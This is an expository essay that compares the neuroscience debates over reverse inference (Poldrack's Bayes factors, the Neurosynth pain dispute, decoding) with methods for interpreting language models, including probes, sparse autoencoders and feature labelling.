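# What the debates over cognitive ontology and reverse inference in neuroscience teach about interpreting neural networks

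## What does it mean to say that a part of a brain or network implements a capability?

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces mental functions such as memory, attention and face recognition. Much of this work is functional localization, which means assigning a function to a particular part of the brain. Neuroscientists have done this largely with brain scanners since the 1990s, and for about two decades they have argued over two practices that came with the scanners. One is reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is engaged because a region associated with it is active. The other is taking for granted psychology's list of mental functions, such as "working memory" or "cognitive control", and looking for the region that goes with each. Such a list, together with the relations among its entries, is a cognitive ontology, and neuroscientists disagree about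 whether the usual one matches anything in the brain.

Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, does something similar with artificial neural networks. Its researchers examine a trained network's insides and report that some part "detects deception" or "implements addition". They need to look because developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A capability here is something the model can do, which researchers usually identify by the model's success on a family of tasks. It is much less clear what it takes for a part to *implement* a capability, and researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

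### How a brain-imaging study works

The standard instrument, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures neural activity indirectly. It tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which rises in a region a few seconds after the neurons there become more active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and records one number per voxel every second or two.

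A single reading is nearly useless because the whole brain is always active, so the experimenter compares a task with a control task. To find regions involved in seeing faces, the experimenter shows volunteers photographs of faces, then photographs of houses or tools. Both tasks require looking, attending and staying awake, and ideally only the faces differ. The experimenter subtracts one average signal from the other in every voxel, tests each difference statistically, and colours in the voxels that pass. The coloured brain pictures therefore show differences between two tasks, and what those differences represent depends on what the control task left out.

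A pair of stimulus sets used like this, one that requires a function and one that doesn't, is called a localizer. The face localizer picks out a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe called the fusiform face area (FFA).

### How a transformer language model is built

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, so each token has one running activity vector that earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

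A layer contains two kinds of parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. In "the capital of France is", for example, a head can copy information from the position of "France" to the position of "is". Neurons work on one token at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the vector along a fixed direction. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each, and its running vector is 768 numbers long. Training adjusts the weights in all these sums until the model predicts text well, without anyone assigning a function to any head or neuron.

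A component is any part that a claim is about. It may be a neuron, an attention head, a direction (a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the activity vector) or a circuit (a set of connected components that together account for a behaviour). A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces confusion over the word "feature" to its two senses. The word can mean the thing inside the model, which philosophers would call the vehicle, or the property in the world that it stands for, which they would call the content. Here it means the thing inside the model.

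### Why researchers do not simply study neurons

Early interpretability researchers studied single neurons and found that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This can work as long as few features are active at once.

A toy case shows how this could work. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activity may be positive or negative, and must keep track of three things: whether a text is in French, whether it is about chess, and whether it is a recipe. It can give each one a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

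- French: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read off a feature by multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. A French text produces the activity (1, 0), which gives 1 for French and −0.5 each for chess and recipe. If we count negative scores as zero, this is exactly right. A French text about chess produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for chess and zero for recipe, so the right features appear at half strength. A French recipe that involves chess produces (0, 0), so all three features score zero. The scheme works because texts rarely combine all three.

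The first neuron's activation rises for French and falls equally for chess and recipes. No single concept describes this neuron, although the network as a whole is orderly. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition is a fundamentally correct account of real networks or only a useful working assumption.

### The main methods

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a model's activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe also yields a direction for that label. Probes find correlations, and they can succeed on activity that has no effect on the model's output.

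A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the model's activity using a few active features out of a great many, and then to rebuild the activity from those features. Researchers use it to try to undo superposition without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. The rebuilding loses information. In one case cited by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced activity inside GPT-4 with the version rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

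The remaining methods intervene on the model's activity. Ablation disables a component, for example by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measures what the model then gets wrong. A drop in performance can have more than one explanation. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, a researcher can take a component's activity from "the capital of Italy is", insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This finds components that matter for the difference between the prompts, but misses those that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activity while it writes and observes how the text changes.

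### Five claims inside one word

"The FFA implements face recognition" could mean any of the following, and so could "this direction implements the model's judgement of what is true".

1. The part is active during the task.
2. An observer can read task-relevant information from the part.
3. The system itself uses that information.
4. The behaviour depends on the part.
5. The part performs a stated step of a stated computation.

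The face localizer shows that the FFA is active in the sense that it responds more to faces than to other objects. For the model, a researcher would collect statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Japan", record the running vector at some middle layer, and find a direction along which activity is higher on average for the true ones. In both cases, the evidence comes from comparing conditions. An attention head outputs something on every input, so knowing only that it is "active" is even less informative than it would be for a brain region. Inferring the process from the activity is also less reliable than it looks.

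Whether anyone can read information from the part is a matter of decoding. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, give the FFA as an example: a linear decoder can tell from fMRI signals there whether a person is seeing a face, but not whose face it is. Identity is easier to decode from a region further forward in the temporal lobe. If that is right, then "the FFA implements face recognition" already goes too far on any reading where recognition means knowing who it is. (It might not be right. A failure to decode from fMRI can also mean that the information is too fine-grained or too brief for the scanner.)

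The choice of decoder matters too. The retina contains enough information for a sufficiently complicated decoder to identify any object a person can see, yet few would say that the retina recognizes objects. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the presence of information from its format, and count information as usable only relative to what the downstream system can do with it. Researchers usually use a linear decoder as a stand-in for that system.

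Burns and colleagues in 2022 and Azaria and Mitchell in 2023 trained probes that could tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell claimed in their title that the model's internal state "knows" when it is lying. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes had often picked up on features that merely correlated with truth in the training data, and so failed on new kinds of statements. Their deeper objection was that even a perfect probe would show only that the researcher can read truth from the activity. To count as something like a belief, the state must also drive the model's behaviour in a way that fits its content.

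That last condition separates use from mere causal influence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with the map exploits the information in it, but someone who mops up spilled milk with it does not, although the map is useful both times. Marks and Tegmark met the condition fairly well for truth. They built more varied datasets, found truth directions, and pushed the models' activity along them. The models began to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. We would expect random damage to garble the answers instead, so this is decent evidence that the models use what the probe found.

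The nearest equivalent in the brain comes from patients who have electrodes in place for medical reasons. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, researchers passed current through face-selective sites in one patient's fusiform cortex. Stimulating one site distorted the patient's view of their own face in the mirror. One eye "became someone else's", and with eyes closed the patient reported seeing a face. Stimulating two other face-selective sites only 1 cm away produced no distortion. This null result from one patient is weak evidence, since the current may have been wrong for those sites. Still, the localizer would have given all three sites the same label.

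Using a part and depending on it are different, and either can occur without the other. Some networks contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, so a model may use a part and still perform well without it. Conversely, people can't recognize faces without a working brainstem to keep them awake, but the brainstem carries no information about faces. Damage in and around the fusiform cortex can leave people unable to recognize faces (prosopagnosia), which is evidence of dependence, though natural injuries rarely match the borders of a region. Pushing activity along the truth directions shows that the models respond to them, but doesn't show that the models depend on them.

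None of this explains what the part *does*. To explain that, someone has to specify a computation and assign the part a step in it. One might propose that the FFA takes in information about shapes and outputs whether a face is present, and that regions further forward then identify whose face it is. The decoding and stimulation results fit this proposal, but they would also fit others, because they don't show how the region gets from shapes to faces. Similarly, the interventions on truth directions show something about what happens after the model has marked a statement as true, but almost nothing about how it came to mark the statement that way.

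For comparison, here is a case where researchers did supply the computation. A small transformer had learned modular addition, that is, to add two numbers *a* and *b* and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. One might have expected it to add and carry. It turned out to represent each number as an angle, 2π*ka*/*p*, for a handful of whole numbers *k*, and to store the sine and cosine of each angle. It then combined these by the school identity

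cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and its counterpart for sines, which give the angle for *a* + *b*. Finally it scored every candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), summed over the different *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. A claim about a component of this network can name the line of the derivation that the component carries out, and can be wrong about it.

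Specifying what a part computes also helps us explain its errors. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If we say that the FFA's function is to detect faces, then its response to an outlet is an error. If we said only that it carries information about whatever excites it, the response would correctly indicate "face or outlet", and there would be no error to explain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly. When the network treats two different inputs as the same and outputs the wrong label, it is natural to say that it misrepresents the inputs and that this helps explain the wrong label.

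### How the two objects of study differ

Experiments are much easier for interpretability researchers than for neuroscientists. If a model's weights are available, researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists this advantage first. Researchers can also run two exact copies of a network on the same input and change a single component in one of them, so any difference that follows comes from that change. Neuroscientists cannot make this comparison because they cannot run the same brain twice from the same starting point.

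The effects of intervening on one brain region also spread to others. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports on a single patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any one of the four regions tested reduced face-selectivity in distant ones, in both hemispheres. So it is hard to say which region such an experiment tests. In a language model, a researcher can set one number to zero and record every consequence, but that one change can still affect several capabilities. In the toy network above, setting the first neuron to zero wipes out French and weakens chess and recipes by a quarter each.

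We also know the training objective, at least in outline. The network learns to predict the next token, and is then usually trained further on what people or automatic graders prefer. Nobody has a comparable specification for the brain. But knowing the objective probably helps less than one would hope, because predicting all the text on the internet is so broad a task that almost any information could be useful for it.

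Anatomy makes brains easier to divide into parts than networks. Brains have cell types, long-range wiring and folds that sit in roughly the same place in everyone, so a neuroscientist can point to the fusiform gyrus before theorizing about it. A network has layers, heads and neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that none of these is the right unit: neurons and heads are polysemantic, layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to stretch across several layers. Sparse autoencoders offer other units, but these vary with the text used to train the autoencoder. For example, autoencoders trained on chats have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on ordinary web text generally lack. Sharkey and colleagues still hope for a method that carves networks "at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition,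 and would judge each one by how well it supports prediction and control for a given purpose. Their view seems safer for now, and a decomposition can still fail by their standard if its predictions turn out to be false.

With differences this large, lessons from one field may not carry over to the other at all. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) gives a reason for doubt by comparing two historical feats of reverse engineering. Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, and the more properties a sample shared with real porcelain, the better the grounds for thinking that it was porcelain. The Soviet Union and its allies cloned IBM's System/360 computers within a few years, and judged the clones by whether they ran IBM's programs. The insides could differ completely, and often did. One model in the Soviet series combined design features not found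 together in any single IBM machine. Because indefinitely many mechanisms can compute the same thing, resemblance between parts is poor evidence about a computer, though it is good evidence about a substance. Guest and colleagues accuse cognitive scientists of mixing the two kinds of reverse engineering by calling the mind a computer and then treating correlations between brain activity and artificial networks as signs of a shared mechanism. They add that neither kind suits a brain, because nobody engineered it.

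Their target is cognitive science, so applying the argument to language models takes a further step. It does count against the inference that a model component must do what the FFA does if their activity is correlated. But interpretability researchers have a different goal from the Soviet engineers, who did not care how IBM's circuits worked as long as the programs ran. The researchers already have the model and want to know which mechanism produces its behaviour. They need to look inside because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The argument also doesn't affect lessons about evidence that never relied on resemblance. For example, a decoder by its nature can succeed on information the system ignores, whether the activity comes from a cortex or a transformer.

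## How strong is the inference from brain activity to a mental process?

Localizer studies rely on forward inference, the step from a known task or process to the activity it produces. Reverse inference goes the other way, and in 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of it in fMRI articles. It usually had three steps:

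1. In this study, task A activated region Z.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. So people use process X in task A.

One of Poldrack's examples comes from an economic game in which players could punish defectors. When players punished effectively, activity rose in their dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that other studies had linked to reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing defectors is rewarding. Another group scanned rats, found more activity in the striatum during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack added that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explains unexpected activity this way.

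### How much does activation raise the odds?

As a deduction, the inference affirms the consequent. "If people use process X, region Z is active; region Z is active; so people are using process X" has the same form as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". The street could be wet because someone washed it. The argument would be valid if region Z were active *only* when people use process X, but few regions are that specialized.

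An invalid deduction can still be decent evidence. Doctors reason in the same way when they diagnose a strep throat from fever and white spots on the tonsils. Reviewers nevertheless began to write of "the reverse inference fallacy", a phrase that Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, said he would never use in a review. His 2006 article was mostly about how much the evidence is worth, and he used Bayes' theorem to work it out:

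P(X | active) = P(active | X) P(X) / [P(active | X) P(X) + P(active | not X) P(not X)]

Here P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task engages process X before anyone looks at the scan. P(active | X) is the probability that the region is active if the task does engage X. The theorem is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

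odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(active | X) / P(active | not X)

The last ratio is the region's selectivity for X, or how much more often the region is active when people use X than when they don't. It is also the Bayes factor of the evidence, because it multiplies the odds. The same formula applies outside the brain. For example, X could be deception and the region could be a feature in a language model.

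Poldrack tried this on the inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates language processing. BrainMap, a database of imaging results, held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers at the time. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in Broca's area and counted how many comparisons showed activity inside it.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
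| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

Broca's area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so the Bayes factor is about 2.3. If we initially think a task is as likely as not to involve language, activity there raises the odds from 1:1 to 2.3:1, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.69. If we start with a probability of 0.1, activity raises the odds from 1:9 to about 1:4, and the probability to only 0.2, so the task still probably doesn't involve language.

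Priors are usually low in reverse inference, because people mostly use it for processes that the task did not deliberately manipulate. They would hardly need it otherwise. Poldrack, following the statistician Harold Jeffreys, treats a Bayes factor below 3 as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. Raising a prior of 0.1 to even odds takes a Bayes factor of 9, near the top of the moderate range.

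The table also shows that fewer than half of the 365 comparisons that activated the region were about language. And 81% of the language comparisons did not activate it, so a lack of activity is almost no evidence against language, lowering a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47. Language comparisons may fail to activate the region partly because many experiments compare one language task with another, and the subtraction removes any activity the two tasks share.

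The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point. The last two columns show the results of applying his Bayes factors to the two priors used above.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Prior of 0.1 becomes | Prior of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

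A larger cube includes more tissue that does other things. In one standard atlas, the part of the frontal lobe that people usually call "Broca's area" is larger than the 20 mm cube. So an author who writes "Broca's area was active" and cites a few language studies is probably relying on a Bayes factor of around 2.

These figures are rough because they depend on which experiments researchers chose to run, which ones the database includes, and categories as coarse as "language". Poldrack advised researchers to estimate selectivity instead of assuming it, to use small regions or perhaps whole networks, and to raise the prior with other evidence. His example is a study of moral dilemmas in which Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion. They also timed the answers. For "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save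 several others, people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate. For impersonal dilemmas, they took longer to call it inappropriate. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, as Greene's group argued, then the response times made emotion a likelier explanation even without the scans.

### Narrowing the alternatives

"Not X" is an odd hypothesis because it lumps together every process other than X. The 8.5% in Poldrack's example is an average over memory, music, attention and everything else in BrainMap, weighted by how often researchers happened to study each. In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed dropping "not X" from the comparison. Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that he recasts reverse inference in terms of likelihoods alone, so that nobody has to assess the priors. The researcher names two rival processes,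 X and Y, and asks how much more probable the activity is under one than under the other: P(active | X) / P(active | Y).

Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve fear, 55% of tasks that involve disgust and 10% of tasks that involve mental arithmetic (the numbers are invented). The region is not selective for fear in any ordinary sense. But activity there is six times as likely in a fear task as in an arithmetic task, so an experimenter choosing between those two learns a good deal from it. It barely helps distinguish fear from disgust.

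However, the conclusion is only comparative. If the participants were in fact disgusted, the six-to-one result in favour of fear over arithmetic is correctly calculated but quite misleading. Machery's version seems right for an experiment designed to compare two serious hypotheses. It is less useful when an author explains an unexpected activation in the discussion section, because usually nobody has listed the rival explanations.

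Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, narrowed the alternatives differently, by calculating selectivity within a given task. If a region responds to both written words and painful heat, its response to heat doesn't matter in an experiment where people only read. The Bayes factor could therefore be high within reading tasks even if it is low across all tasks.

Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis, and noted that he and Anthony Wagner had made a similar point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. But he objected, fairly, that researchers are rarely in the situation it describes. They almost always use reverse inference in kinds of task where they don't know what to expect, so they have no earlier results from the same task. To apply Hutzler's method to the rats, for example, one would need scans of suckling mothers whose enjoyment was already known.

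### Choosing between theories without naming the process

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, a companion piece to Poldrack's article, suggested a use of brain scans that doesn't depend on selectivity. He called it "forward inference", but he meant something more specific than the step from a known process to its activity. His method tests two theories against each other using two experimental conditions. According to the first theory, the conditions involve the same processes. According to the second, they differ in at least one. If the patterns of brain activity differ in kind, and not only in degree, that is evidence for the second theory. In the extreme case, it doesn't matter which regions show the difference.

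His example is recognition memory. People study a list of words and later pick them out from new ones. For each word they recognize, they answer "remember" if they recall some detail of having seen it, and "know" if it is merely familiar. In single-process theories, both answers depend on one quantity, memory strength, which is higher for "remember". In dual-process theories, they depend on different mixtures of recollection and familiarity. Henson's group found that a region in the posterior cingulate cortex was more active for "remember", while one in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know".

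A change in memory strength alone would not obviously raise activity in one region and lower it in another. But it could if one region inhibits the other, so Henson added a requirement that activity in both regions had to change in the same direction relative to a baseline in at least one of the two conditions. The baseline here was new words that people correctly rejected, and the results met this requirement. The inference still assumes that the same process does not move from one region to another within a single experiment.

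Henson's group suspected that the frontal region had more to do with double-checking a doubtful answer than with memory, so in a follow-up experiment they asked people how confident they were. If activity there tracked memory strength, it should have changed steadily from "surely new" through the two unsure answers to "surely old". Instead it was highest for the unsure answers, whether "old" or "new". The two original conditions had differed in a process, but the extra process may have been checking rather than a second kind of memory, which a single-process theorist can accept. Henson reports that later studies have generally favoured dual-process theories, though the conclusion from this pair of experiments depended on which theories were considered.

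Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, put that dependence into a formula. The probability of a theory, given some imaging results, depends on its prior and on how well it predicts the results, relative to how well every other theory predicts them, weighted by its own prior. Henson's method is the case with two theories, so it still needs the priors it seemed to avoid, but for theories instead of processes. Heit also found that theories often make no predictions about the brain that scans could test. Many studies had looked for activity in the left or right hemisphere to test whether people reason with logical rules or with spatial models, but he doubted that supporters of either theory would abandon it over the result.

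Henson's method cannot replace reverse inference either. As Henson himself says, researchers have to treat activity in the same place as a sign of the same process to tell whether a second experiment has replicated the first.

### Neurosynth and the dispute over pain

A bigger database should help if the problem is that nobody knows how selective regions are. Tal Yarkoni and colleagues presented one, called Neurosynth, in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). Their program extracts from each published article the brain locations where it reports activity and the psychological terms it uses often, such as "pain" or "working memory". The database covered more than 14,000 studies by the time Calzavarini and Cevolani wrote. For any location and any term, Neurosynth compares how often articles that use the term report activity there with how often other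 articles do. This gives the two probabilities that Poldrack had worked out by hand for one region and one category.

A word in an article is only a proxy for a mental process. The program also can't supply the prior. About 16% of the studies use the term "memory" and about 3.5% use "pain", but those numbers reflect what scientists choose to study. Yarkoni's team therefore set the prior to 50% for every term on the website so that users could compare terms.

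In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. Researchers had also linked the region to detecting errors, handling conflict and much else. Lieberman and Eisenberger's own 2003 inference from activity there, that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain, would be much stronger if little besides pain activated the region. At eight points in the region, they compared "pain" with three groups of rival terms, for executive processes, conflict and salience, and "pain" had the highest z-scores at all eight. They concluded that pain was "the only psychological phenomenon that can be reliably inferred" from activity there.

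Yarkoni replied within weeks, first in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* and then at greater length. His main objection was to treating a z-score as a measure of how strongly activity indicates a process. A z-score measures how surprising the data would be if the term and the activity were unrelated. It grows with the strength of the association, but also with the number of studies.

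An invented example shows how z-scores and Bayes factors can rank terms differently. Suppose a database has 14,000 articles. Term A appears in 2,000 of them, and 14% of those report activity in a certain region, compared with 10% of the rest. Term B appears in only 100, and 20% of those report activity there, again compared with 10% of the rest. A standard test gives a z-score of about 5.4 for A and 3.3 for B, but the Bayes factor is only 1.4 for A and 2 for B. Ranking the terms by z-score therefore puts A first, even though activity in the region is stronger evidence for B.

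In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni calculated the probabilities to show that this mattered in practice. With a prior of 3.5%, the probability that a study concerns pain, given activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, was no higher than 10% at most points. It reached 15 to 20% in the posterior insula, a region further to the side. Throughout the cingulate region, the probability was substantially higher for "motor" than for pain, although the z-scores were mostly higher for pain. Of the terms he plotted, "motor" would be the best guess from activity there "by a landslide".

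That comparison is less damning than it looks, because Yarkoni's ranking largely reflects how often scientists study movement. About 18% of the studies in Neurosynth use the term "motor", so the probability would be 18% even if activity in the region carried no information about movement. Yarkoni acknowledged this. He thought the observed frequencies were no more realistic than the artificial 50%, and wrote that the choice of prior tends to outweigh the effect of the scan. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that the two natural ways of scoring a reverse inference can give different results. The posterior probability measures how likely the process is once we have seen the activity, while the Bayes factor measures how much the activity changes the odds. Pain might well score higher than movement on the Bayes factor.

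At most points in the dorsal anterior cingulate, activity raises the probability of pain from 3.5% to no more than 10%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3 or less. A factor of 3 is slightly stronger evidence than activity in Broca's area provides for language, but it is far too weak to support an inference from activity to pain unless there was already good reason to expect pain in the study.

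Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that "selective" has a strong sense, in which pain and only pain activates the region, and a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They claimed only the weak sense. Yarkoni thought this was an abuse of the word, and his objection seems right, because if the list of terms is short enough, every region will respond more reliably to one of them than to the rest. Read literally, the weak definition also concerns how often pain produces activity, but they wanted to infer pain from activity.

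Tor Wager, Yarkoni and others then published a critical letter in the journal that had carried the original paper. In *Reply to Wager et al*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) responded with their own posterior probabilities, based on what they called "fair priors". If "fair" means equal for every term, ranking terms by posterior probability is the same as ranking them by Bayes factor. That comparison is more defensible than their original one, but it cannot be used to work out how probable pain is in a real experiment, where the priors are not equal.

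Yarkoni concluded that activity in this region lets us infer "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study. Calzavarini and Cevolani find him too pessimistic about reverse inference in general. They distinguish accepting a hypothesis because of the activity from using the activity to decide which hypotheses to test, and argue that the second is common and reasonable. For example, Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to study the striatum, which most researchers associate with reward and movement. They found that one part of it, the posterior caudate, was associated with terms for working memory and arithmetic. Earlier researchers had apparently missed this because studies of those functions mostly report activity in the cortex. A researcher can think the link worth testing without believing that the posterior caudate does arithmetic. Poldrack made a similar point in 2011, calling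 reverse inference a useful way to generate hypotheses, especially when it is based on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature.

### Predicting a mental state and explaining it

Neurosynth tests each location separately, but a classifier trained on many voxels together can support much stronger inferences. In a 2013 study, Wager and colleagues applied heat ranging from warm to painful and trained a classifier on the scans. It identified 93% of the painful conditions and wrongly flagged 7% of the others, which amounts to a Bayes factor of about 13. That is strong evidence by Jeffreys' convention, although the classifier only had to distinguish painful heat from milder heat. Such classifiers tend to be accurate within a narrow setting. As of 2017, there was little evidence that they worked on new sites, experimental designs and groups of people, according to *Decoding brain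 activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*.

Even if they did carry over perfectly, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, we would still not know how the brain produces pain. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable sign that the process is going on, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the activity be a sign *because* the region's function is to carry out the process. A blood test for haemoglobin A1C is an excellent indicator of diabetes but doesn't measure its cause. Likewise, if one region carries out a process and always triggers activity in a second, a classifier can use either region to detect the process. A scientist who wants to understand lying needs to know which region the classifier is using, even if a court that only wants to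 detect lies might not care.

Classifiers do use regions that we have good reason to think are irrelevant. Two tasks often require different hand movements, so a classifier can use motor cortex activity to tell them apart even if the experimenter is studying memory. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can’t Do* mentions a study that decoded the processing of reinforcement (rewards and penalties) from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It would be strange to conclude that all of these voxels process reinforcement.

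One might hope to find the important regions by looking at which voxels the classifier weights most heavily. That doesn't work either, and simple algebra shows why. Let voxel 1 record a signal *s* that differs between two tasks, plus some noise *n* from the scanner, and let voxel 2 record only the noise:

voxel 1 = *s* + *n*

voxel 2 = *n*

The best classifier subtracts the second voxel from the first, which leaves exactly *s*. Voxel 2 gets as large a weight as voxel 1, although it carries no information about the task. Stefan Haufe and colleagues constructed a case in which the uninformative region gets twice the weight of the informative one. Critics replied that this happens only when the signal is weak compared with the noise, but as Weiskopf says, researchers often don't know whether this is true of their data.

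The weights can also change from one training run to the next. In one study he cites, researchers adjusted a setting that controls how simple the classifier's weights must be. The most accurate version was right about 72% of the time, but its pattern of weights did not reproduce at all (a correlation of 0). When the correlation rose to 0.5, accuracy fell to 50%. A researcher who chooses the most accurate classifier may therefore get a brain map that would change if the classifier were trained again.

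Even with a stable map, the problem remains that one region can have several functions. André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from activity in the parietal lobe whether people were moving their eyes left or right. They then applied the unaltered classifier to scans of people doing arithmetic, counting addition as "right" and subtraction as "left". It was correct about 55% of the time overall, with 61% for addition and 49% for subtraction. Perhaps the region does something that both eye movements and addition require, but we can't tell what from the classifier.

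Weiskopf still sees decoding as a way to find places to investigate and facts that a later explanation has to fit. For instance, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues could decode whether people were looking at something animate from activity in regions all along the pathway that processes visual objects. But only some of those regions had activity that correlated with how quickly people sorted the pictures into categories. The correlation doesn't show that the brain uses this activity to make the decision, but it gives some reason to look in those regions first.

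## What may we conclude when a feature inside a model is active?

The most common reverse inference in interpretability starts from a feature's label. A researcher runs a language model on a text, sees that a feature labelled "deception" is active, and concludes that the model is being deceptive. How well supported that conclusion is depends partly on how the feature got its label.

### How a feature gets its name

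A sparse autoencoder produces features without names, and nothing in its training guarantees that a given feature will make sense to a person. Researchers usually name the features afterwards, in three steps:

1. They run the model on a large collection of text and keep passages that activate the feature, typically the ones that activate it most.
2. A person or another language model looks for what these passages have in common and writes a short description.
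3. A second reader, usually also a language model, gets the description and some new passages, and guesses which of them activate the feature. The more accurate the guesses, the better the description scores.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" as representing mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" as representing typos. People can't label every feature in an autoencoder by hand, because there are typically between 16,384 and 262,144 of them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source version for sparse autoencoders.

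Suppose a feature passes the third step with the description "deception". We have learned a fact about texts, which is that the passages in this collection that activate the feature are mostly about deception. The reverse inference comes later, when someone sees the feature active during a conversation and concludes from its name that the model is being deceptive. This assumes that the feature tracks deception by the model rather than deception as a topic, and that what held in the original collection also holds in this conversation. But researchers could have named the feature after seeing it activate on spy novels and fraud trials, and it could be active now because a user has asked for a summary of a fraud trial.

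The third step can't catch this mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that Bills's team had acknowledged that a label can score well whether it describes what a feature does or something that merely correlates with it. That correlation can disappear as soon as the texts change.

### What the top examples leave out

If a feature is active on 100,000 of the 100 million tokens in a dataset, a researcher who reads the 20 strongest examples has seen one in 5,000 of its activations. The weaker activations may have little to do with the strongest. All 20 top examples could be about deception while the feature responds weakly to irony, haggling and card games. If the researcher counts any activity above zero as a detection, most detections will come from the weaker activations, which the researcher never examined. Kim and colleagues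 reduced this problem by dividing each feature's activations into four bands by strength and taking five examples from each.

Even if we sample activations more evenly, we still miss texts where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. One researcher in their study found such a case by comparing two features. The first activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second activated only on "state". Each description looked accurate on its own, but together they suggested that the first feature covered every word with the prefix except "state", an odd exception that nobody would guess from that feature's examples.

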